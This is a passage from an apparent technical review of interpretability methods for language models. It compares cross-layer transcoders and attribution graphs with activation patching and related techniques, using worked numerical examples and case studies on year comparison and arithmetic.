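The vector z lists the feature activations, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream when active. Training minimises the squared error of the output plus a penalty on active features.

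To check whether such features are readable, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older dictionary method that re-expresses the activations at one point in the model instead of imitating a layer. Without knowing which network each feature came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

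This design is a per-layer transcoder, because each one writes only to its own layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

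Here a(ℓ′) is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ′. The whole CLT is trained jointly, once per model. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Their normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

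CLTs make graphs shorter. Models often repeat a signal over several layers, apparently to stop it from being drowned out as the residual stream grows, and per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a separate feature. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on the same model and prompts. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer transcoders produced a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

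Shorter paths can also omit steps that the original model performs. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it is less accurate if the original model does work that way.

Researchers also use per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied them to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which requires no transcoder.

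### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The simplest way to use a CLT is to replace all the MLP outputs with its reconstructions and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half of these prompts, partly because small errors in early layers compound in later ones.

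For each prompt they want to study, they therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the original in three ways:

- Transcoder features replace the neurons of every MLP.
- At each layer and token position, an error term adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
- The attention patterns and the normalisation denominators keep the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. (A transformer rescales the stream before each component reads it, and the denominator is the number it divides by.)

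The local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong and would guarantee a perfect match even if the transcoder were useless.

Circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, meaning that doubling the first feature's activation doubles its effect. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, which carries it forward unchanged. An attention head normally does a nonlinear calculation to determine where to attend, then applies a fixed matrix to the information at those positions. With the pattern frozen, only the matrix multiplication is left. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. The receiving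 feature then takes the dot product of the result with its encoder vector. All of these steps are linear. The MLPs are nonlinear, but transcoder features replace them, and a route through a third feature counts as two separate effects.

The one remaining nonlinearity is that a feature stays at zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The linear effects therefore add up to the feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold applies.

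Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

### Calculating the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token position, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten. Prompt tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path starts at one of them.

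The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the effect that one unit of activation in s has on t's pre-activation. The name reflects the fact that no such weight is stored in the model. In the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders and two features at the same token position, the virtual weight along the residual stream is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If attention carries the signal from another position, the head's matrix and its frozen attention weight enter the product as well. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, and the virtual weight adds up the effects of all those that write before the target's layer.

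Suppose feature F has an activation of 5 and a decoder vector of (2, 1), and feature G has an encoder vector of (0.3, 0.2). The virtual weight is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the edge from F to G has a weight of 5 × 0.8 = 4. The table shows this edge in a small graph with one token, one error node and one output.

| Target | Incoming edges | Pre-activation (or logit) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature F | token +4, error +1 | 5 |
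| Feature G | F +4, error −1 | 3 |
| Output | F +2, G +2 | 4 |

The weights of the edges into each target add up to its pre-activation, so the graph fully accounts for each feature's activation, but only with the error nodes included.

An attribution edge gives its source node's exact contribution to the target node's pre-activation within the local replacement model, whereas an EAP score estimates an edge's effect on the model's final output. Computing an attribution edge also doesn't require a second prompt. Because each target node has its own pre-activation, circuit tracing needs a backward pass for every target, while EAP needs only one in total. To limit the work, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt.

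The part of the virtual weight that runs along the residual stream is the same for every prompt, so it might be possible to map the whole model at once. Dunefsky and colleagues used these fixed weights to interpret a feature in GPT-2 small without looking at any text. The tokens with the strongest direct effect on the feature included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so it seems to respond to eastern European surnames. But when Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between large numbers of features, many of the largest weights connected features that were never active together in their data. Such weights probably have no effect in practice. A graph for a single prompt mostly avoids this problem because it includes only features that were active on that prompt.

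### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output over all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each target's incoming edges add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

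B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of A cover paths with one edge, those of A² paths with two edges, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If there are several output tokens, the method weights each by its probability.

In the tiny graph, F and G each supply half of the output's input. F also supplies 0.8 of G's input, so its influence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while G's is 0.5. The token supplies 0.8 of F's input, so its influence is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The error node accounts for the remaining 0.28. Its edge to G is negative but still counts towards this total, because influence measures how much a node affects the answer, whether it helps or hinders.

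Pruning then keeps the smallest set of nodes whose influence adds up to 80% of the total, followed by the smallest set of their edges that adds up to 98%. This typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The procedure uses only arithmetic on the edge weights, whereas ACDC reruns the model with the discarded parts ablated.

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features and not through error nodes:

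- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, and so passes only through features on its way.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or features, averaged over nodes with more weight on the influential ones.

The tiny graph has a replacement score of 0.72. Features F and G each get 0.8 of their input from non-error nodes, and the output gets all of its input from them, so the completeness score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 1), or about 0.88. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit, whereas an error node near the start of a path lowers the replacement score even if features explain every later step.

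When a graph is pruned, the discarded nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues reported how this affected the graph for one acronym prompt:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An attribution graph's completeness score is unrelated to circuit completeness, where lower is better. It also isn't a measure of faithfulness, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the 55 nodes would preserve 70% of the behaviour if everything else were ablated.

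The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, a CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several newer CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base and tested them on the same 100 prompts. The best had a replacement score of 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the output still began in error nodes.

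Their results also show that a higher replacement score doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. A CLT with 452 active features per token reconstructed the MLP outputs worst of the four they tested but had the second-highest score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

### From features to a hypothesis

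A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which a person has to interpret. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it strongly, the output tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They then group features that play a similar role on the prompt into a supernode, which they treat as one unit.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The differences between them might matter on another prompt.

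Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used supernodes to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" also skipped the Texas step. The grouped graph suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test on the original model, namely that the Texas step contributes to the answer. As predicted, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

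Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of such interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But grouping features still involves judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

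Labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activations of addition features on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that they had mislabelled some features by relying on text examples alone. One that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few topics other than addition allow such a complete check.

A supernode may not carry over from one prompt to another. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. A supernode that represents "say 'during'" on one prompt may therefore have different members on another.

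The simplified diagrams researchers publish leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues often omit features that are necessary but uninformative, such as those identifying a prompt as a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining supernodes explain. The replacement and completeness scores apply to the larger graph that the diagram simplifies.

### What the method needs

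Unlike patching and the automated searches, circuit tracing can start from a single prompt, without a corrupted version or a set of examples and a metric. The researcher doesn't need a hypothesis in advance. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs for the model's most likely next tokens by default, though users can choose another target, such as a logit difference.

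A second prompt is useful when the explanation depends on a feature that was inactive on the first prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. By default, a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features because it includes only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about familiar people with prompts about invented ones such as "Michael Batkin", much as a patching study compares clean and corrupted prompts.

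The method's main requirement is a transcoder for every MLP layer, which takes a lot of compute to train for a large model. When Hanna and colleagues released their library, ready-made transcoders were available for Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Someone also has to spend time labeling features and grouping them. Even after this work, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

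## Why can the methods give different answers about the same network?

Patching, learned masks and attribution graphs can give different answers about the same network even when every calculation is exact, because they measure different quantities. A network with a single feature is small enough to compare all the methods by hand on the same two prompts.

### One feature, every method

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Suppose a model has a feature h that promotes the answer "Germany", and that

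h = ReLU(s + c − 2)

Here, s is a signal that the answer should be a country, and c is the evidence from the leader's name that the country is Germany. Both prompts ask for a country, so s is the same for both. The numbers below are invented, and c can be negative because it stands for the combined effect of several earlier nodes.

| Prompt | s | c | s + c − 2 | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Merkel) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
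| Corrupted (Biden) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Copying the corrupted value of c into the clean run gives h = ReLU(2 − 1 − 2) = 0, so h falls by 3. Copying the corrupted value of s does not change h. In the opposite direction, copying the clean value of c into the corrupted run raises h from 0 to 3, and copying the clean value of s again has no effect.

The gradient estimates are less consistent. On the clean prompt, h changes by 1 for each unit of c, and patching would change c by 4, so an EAP-style estimate is 4. That is too high because h reaches zero when c does, and lowering c further to −1 has no effect. Nanda's original version of attribution patching took the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead. There h is off and a slight change in c would not turn it on, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. Averaging the gradient along the path from c = −1 to c = 3 gives the right answer.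 The gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.75 and the estimate is 4 × 0.75 = 3. EAP-IG with five steps gets 3.2, because four of its five sampled points have a gradient of 1.

In the attribution graph, each edge is the source's value times its weight. Both weights are 1, so the edge from c is 3 and the edge from s is 2. The edges add up to 5, and the constant −2 inside h brings the pre-activation to 3. Zero ablation gives the same values as the edges. Setting c to zero lowers h by 3, to ReLU(2 − 2) = 0, and setting s to zero lowers it by 2, to ReLU(3 − 2) = 1.

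| Method | Size of c's effect | Size of s's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, in either direction | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged along the path | 3 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, averaging the two prompts | 2 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution edge | 3 | 2 |

A learned mask can give the same answer as either group, depending on what values the removed inputs take. Suppose the search minimises the error in h plus λ for every input it keeps. If removed inputs take their corrupted values, dropping s causes no error, so the search drops it for any positive λ. If removed inputs become zero, dropping s causes an error of 2, and the search keeps both inputs as long as λ is below 1.5.

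### Explaining a difference or an activation

Patching shows why h was active on the Merkel prompt but inactive on the Biden prompt. Only c can explain that difference, because nothing else differs between the prompts. An attribution graph explains why h was active at all, and s is part of that explanation because h would have been 1 instead of 3 without it.

Patching is designed to leave out what the prompts share. Nanda's *how to think about activation patching* explains that this lets researchers study one circuit without first understanding the many others active on the same input.

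The corrupted prompt therefore determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give several possible corrupted prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Using an Italian translation of the same sentence locates the parts that represent the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. In the Merkel example, a corrupted prompt that named Merkel but did not ask for a country might have s = 0 and c = 3. Patching would then give s an effect of 2 and c an effect of 0. To find both inputs, researchers can use both corrupted prompts.

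An attribution graph also has a baseline, which is zero. Each edge shows how much the target's pre-activation would fall if the source were zero and nothing else changed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as sparse features. Zero is therefore a more natural baseline for a transcoder feature than for an attention head.

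Even so, zero ablation matches the edges here only because of the numbers chosen. If the constant in h were −4 instead of −2, h would be 1 on the clean prompt. The edges would still be 3 and 2, but ablating either input would lower h by only 1, because h cannot fall below zero.

Attribution also picks up parts that do much the same job on every prompt, because it compares each source with zero. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) found this with a different attribution method, which traces how much each component contributes to the residual stream. On IOI, that method found most of the known heads along with generic ones, and subtracting the results for contrasting prompts removed the generic ones. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both this method and path patching, and describes the circuits from this method as larger and more generic.

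Patching is the better choice when the research question already contains a comparison, such as why a model answers one version of a prompt correctly and fails on another. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, are a convenient case because, as *reward-lens* (2026) points out, each item in their training data already pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. An attribution graph is more useful when there is no natural second prompt, or when the researcher doesn't yet know which comparison would be informative.

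Attribution can also explain why a model prefers one output to another on the same prompt. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) examines why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" instead of "crying". An attribution graph can do something similar if its target is the difference between two logits. A feature that raises both logits equally then has no direct edge to the target, but it still contributes indirectly if it affects another feature that raises one logit more than the other.

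The contrast can also be between two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs from features that represent what changed between a base model and a reasoning model. One graph traces what led the reasoning model to write "Wait" before reconsidering its answer.

### Inactive features and backups

On the Biden prompt, the "Germany" feature h is 0, so by default it has no node in the attribution graph. The graph therefore cannot show that s was pushing h up by 2 or that c was pushing it down by 1. A researcher who wants to know why h stayed off can find out by patching, since replacing c with its clean value turns h on.

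This matters whenever a model's answer depends on a feature being suppressed, as with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it is relevant. But doing so gives up some of the advantage of starting without a hypothesis, and a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. They suggest searching for features that a single ablation would switch on, but leave this to future work.

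Backup components, like the heads that take over name copying in GPT-2 small, cause a related disagreement. If part B is a backup for part A, B does nothing on a normal run, so an attribution graph attributes the output to A and omits B. But ablating A has little effect, because B takes over. Mueller compares this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle, where the first rock breaks it but the second would have broken it a moment later if the first had missed.

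Both results are correct, because the graph describes what produced the answer on this run and the ablation shows what would happen without A. A researcher can find B by ablating A and then testing the remaining parts again. Backups usually compensate only in part, so the original component can usually still be detected. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

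Patching one part at a time can also miss two active parts when either alone is enough to produce the answer, but Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model. When several parts contribute to the same answer, their effects usually add up, and removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

### Contributions that cancel out

Suppose three units contribute to an output. Unit p adds 3, q subtracts 3 and r adds 2, so the output is 2. On the corrupted prompt, all three contribute 0.

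| Unit | Contribution | Share of influence | Change in output when patched alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | +3 | 37.5% | −3 |
| q | −3 | 37.5% | +3 |
| r | +2 | 25% | −2 |

Influence ignores signs, so p and q both rank above r. Yet patching p and q together leaves the output at exactly 2.

Among the patching methods, the result depends on whether the search changes units one at a time or together. EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so it also puts p and q first. ACDC removes one edge at a time and keeps both if its threshold is below 3. A learned mask can drop both at once, which causes no error and avoids the penalty for keeping them, so the best mask contains only r. That circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but omits the two largest contributions.

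Only r belongs in the circuit if the goal is to find the smallest set of parts that produces the answer. An account of what the model is doing should also include p and q, because they might represent evidence for and against an answer, and they might not balance on another prompt.

Leaving out negative contributions can also make a poor circuit look good. Suppose the positive parts of a model add 6 to the logit difference and the negative parts subtract 3. A circuit with half the positive contributions and none of the negative ones then gives 3, the same as the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Measuring KL divergence helps because it penalises any departure from the model's output, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

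A single node's effects can also cancel. Suppose a node raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If a gradient estimate puts the indirect effect at −9.9, that estimate is only 10% off, but the total comes out as 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching missed important nodes for this reason. To reduce these misses, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate the scores, and average their absolute values. Unsigned influence greatly overstates such a node's importance, because it treats the two routes as if they reinforced each other.

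### What the number on an edge measures

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores are in units of the final output metric, while edges in an attribution graph are in units of the target node's pre-activation. An attribution edge can therefore be large even when its target has little effect on the output.

Suppose each unit of h adds 0.5 to the logit difference, and other features add 1.5 in total. The middle column below gives the scores for the edge from c to h in this case, and the last column gives them if each unit of h adds only 0.01.

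| Score for the edge from c to h | h adds 0.5 per unit | h adds 0.01 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP score, in logit difference | −2 | −0.04 |
| True effect of patching, in logit difference | −1.5 | −0.03 |
| Attribution edge, in h's pre-activation | 3 | 3 |
| Share of influence on the output | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The attribution edge stays at 3 even when h hardly affects the answer. It also can't be compared with an edge of 3 into another feature, because that feature's pre-activation might typically be 1 or 100. The influence scores used for pruning put all edges on a common scale. In the middle column, c supplies 3 of the 5 units that flow into h, and h supplies 1.5 of the 3 units that flow into the output, so the edge's score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Ranking edges by these scores comes closer to what EAP measures, but each score is an unsigned share, not a predicted change in the logit difference.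 EAP's gradients also include effects through attention patterns, which an attribution graph holds fixed.

A chain of strong edges doesn't guarantee that its first node matters to the output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them and ducks. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, a node in a network can activate a helpful feature but also trigger something else that cancels the benefit.

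A search that keeps only nodes with a large effect on the output can leave important features unexplained. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer-3 feature for succession, the step from one number to the next, but no edges led into it. Mueller then applied the same method to the same model and prompts, using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained features for individual numbers in layer 0, number sequences in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained features for numbered citations, which may reflect the choice of prompts more than the way the model counts.

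The output metric is the right choice for finding which parts to edit or remove to change an answer. Learning how the model builds an intermediate concept requires measuring the effect on that concept. Patching can measure either effect, because any activation inside the model can serve as its metric.

### One prompt or a whole task

Researchers usually average patching scores over a dataset, whereas an attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Suppose that, in a task with ten prompts, patching unit c changes the output by 3 on one prompt and by 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.3. Patching unit d changes the output by 0.5 on every prompt. The average scores will rank d above c, but a graph of the one prompt where c matters may put c at the top. The average is suited to finding what the model generally relies on for the task, and the graph to investigating one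 particular answer.

Effects that change sign can cancel out when averaged over prompts, just as they can when summed over token positions. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

An average can also blend separate mechanisms. The list-continuation circuit combined a general mechanism for finding the next number with one that copies earlier items. A circuit like this describes the task as a whole but doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed on a given prompt.

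Results from a single prompt can reflect quirks of that prompt. In Nanda's IOI example, GPT-2 small is biased toward "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total logit difference, because "John" is the more common name. Adding prompts with the two names swapped cancels this bias. With only one prompt, it is hard to distinguish this bias from the mechanism that identifies the right name.

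In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find a general algorithm, researchers must study many related prompts and work out what they have in common. The review leaves automatic merging of graphs to future work.

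Averaging over a dataset doesn't make a patching circuit fully general. Nanda points out that the IOI study tested its heads only on IOI-style sentences, so the same heads could do something quite different on other text.

Ameisen and colleagues tried a partial way of averaging attributions over many prompts. For a source feature s and a target feature t, they calculate

w(s→t) × average[a(s) × a(t)] / average[a(t)]

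where w(s→t) is the part of the virtual weight that runs along the residual stream, and a(s) and a(t) are the two activations. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted towards tokens on which the target is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero, which removes large weights that have no effect in practice. But it also removes a connection in which one feature always keeps the other switched off.

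## Do they agree on how models compare and add numbers?

Researchers have used both attribution graphs and patching to explain how a model picks a later year and how it adds two numbers. The main studies of the first task all used GPT-2 small, so their findings are easy to compare. For addition, the patching studies used open models, while the best-known attribution graphs describe Anthropic's own models, so comparing the methods means combining separate studies of different models.

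### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, worked out by hand the Greater-Than circuit that ACDC later recovered. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured

probability difference = P(endings above 32) − P(endings of 32 or below)

The score ranges from −1, when all the probability is on invalid years, to 1, when it is all on valid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. In the corrupted prompts, the start year always ended in 01, which makes nearly every ending valid. A component that receives the corrupted year should therefore stop favouring 40 over 20.

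Path patching identified a two-stage circuit. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 (counting from 0) carry the start year to the final position. There, the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11, turn it into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 acts mainly through the other three MLPs.

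When everything outside the circuit received the corrupted year, the model scored 0.727, about 89% of its normal performance. When only the circuit received the corrupted year, the score fell to −0.366, meaning the model gave invalid endings more probability than valid ones. The circuit therefore did well on tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

Hanna and colleagues also patched the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 one at a time, and most had almost no effect. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores over the possible years, multiplied by its activation. A single neuron therefore can't move the cut-off from 32 to 60 when the start year changes. But the patterns of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of greater-than.

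The researchers could not tell whether these neurons compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years. The MLPs' inputs arrange the start years in numerical order, which suggests that they represent magnitude to some extent, but ablating the dimensions that carry this order barely changed performance. The circuit also responds to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and the model wrongly predicts a start year after 1732.

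### The same task with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues traced a greater-than prompt with per-layer transcoders. The most important features were in MLP 10 and received information through head 1 of layer 9. Both components belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found. Across 100 start years, the most variable MLP 10 features responded to years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed. These features were strongly connected, through the same attention head, to layer-0 features for two-digit numbers.

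Dunefsky and colleagues then compared features and neurons using the same model, task and probability-difference metric. They kept only a few features or neurons in layer 10 and set the others to zero. Features did better when fewer than 24 units were kept, and a handful of features recovered most of the performance. Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply, perhaps because that feature promotes all years about equally.

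The design may have favoured features. Zero is a less natural baseline for neurons, and the researchers chose units by how much their activations varied, not by how much they affected the answer.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT with about 590,000 features to GPT-2 small. Goodfire, an interpretability company, drew an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the graph's features linked the "11" token to the final position, and the features were densest in the later layers. The researchers then ran about 100 start years through the model to see which endings the most influential features promoted. The features varied a lot:

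- One layer-8 feature promoted endings above about 60 almost regardless of the start year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another was active only for start years from 06 to 14. It promoted endings from about 10 to 30 and suppressed higher ones.
- A third contributed only when the start year was 11, and promoted endings around 11.
- A fourth promoted low endings and suppressed high ones, the reverse of what the task requires.

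The neurons in the original study covered broader ranges of start years than the transcoder features. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues attribute the narrow features to transcoder training, which penalises active features and so favours one feature that fires for 1711 over several broad ones that fire for most years. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a sum of broad neuron patterns as a set of special cases.

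| | Hanna and colleagues | Dunefsky and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Path patching | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
| How the year reaches the final position | Heads in layers 5–9 | Head 1 of layer 9 | Not examined in detail |
| Where the model favours later years | MLPs 8–11 | Mainly MLP 10 | Mostly features in later layers |
| Units inside the MLPs | Neurons whose patterns add up | Features for ranges of years | Broad and very narrow features |
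| Test on the task | Corrupting the circuit or the rest | Removing features or neurons | None |

The studies agree that information moves from the start year to the final position, where late MLPs do most of the computation. The CLT agrees less closely on which layers matter, because a layer-8 feature can also stand in for the outputs of MLPs 9, 10 and 11. The studies differ on what happens inside the MLPs, and only the first two tested their accounts by changing the model's computation.

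### A puzzling parity feature

Goodfire found a feature that is active when the start year is odd. It promotes even endings and suppresses odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. Yet it ranked 6th out of 146 features by its effect on the ending "20". In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". The researchers suggest it represents opposites in general, including odd and even.

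The path-patching study would probably have missed such a feature even if GPT-2 small relied on it. For the start year 1711, the corrupted year is 1701. Both are odd, so the feature should be active on both prompts, and patching would change little. The probability difference also groups all later years together, so moving probability from 21 to 20 leaves the score unchanged when the start year ends in 11.

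The patching circuit doesn't include a parity mechanism, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks one. However, Goodfire did not ablate the parity feature to see whether the model's answers changed. It multiplied each feature's activation by the feature's output weights, which measures the feature's direct contribution in isolation. For several features, the results didn't match the texts that activated them most. For instance, the feature that contributed only after 1711 was active before many kinds of small number in other text. A better test would ablate the parity feature and measure the balance between odd and even endings.

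### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models, focusing on Llama3-8B. They patched each attention head and MLP with its value from another arithmetic prompt. A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

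They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the middle and late MLPs. To see what each neuron did, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple rule, or heuristic. One subtraction neuron, for example, was active when the result was between 150 and 180 and promoted numbers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even or when the result had a certain remainder. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

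No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68. Each one raises the logit of 158 a little, along with the logits of other numbers that fit the rule, and 158 wins because it fits the most rules or fits them most strongly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and tested it in two ways:

1. They removed all the neurons for one rule. On prompts that fit the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. On other prompts, it usually fell less.
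2. For each prompt, they removed neurons whose rules should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules.

These results show that the rules predict which neurons matter for a given prompt, but not that the rules fully describe those neurons. The researchers chose the categories, and they counted a neuron as a match if its strongest prompts overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the approach to arithmetic written as symbols, text and code. In three Llama models, the neurons mostly kept the same heuristics across formats, though less so for division.

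### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different account using some of the same models. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, and each also includes an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Instead of starting with neurons, they asked how the residual stream represents a number a, and fitted it with

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

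The matrix C places these nine values in the model's much larger activation space. Each period T works like a dial with T equally spaced positions, and the plain a adds a straight line, which turns the circles into a helix. To add two numbers, a model could rotate each dial by the sum of the two angles. This is known as the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the dials would read:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
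|---|---|---|---|
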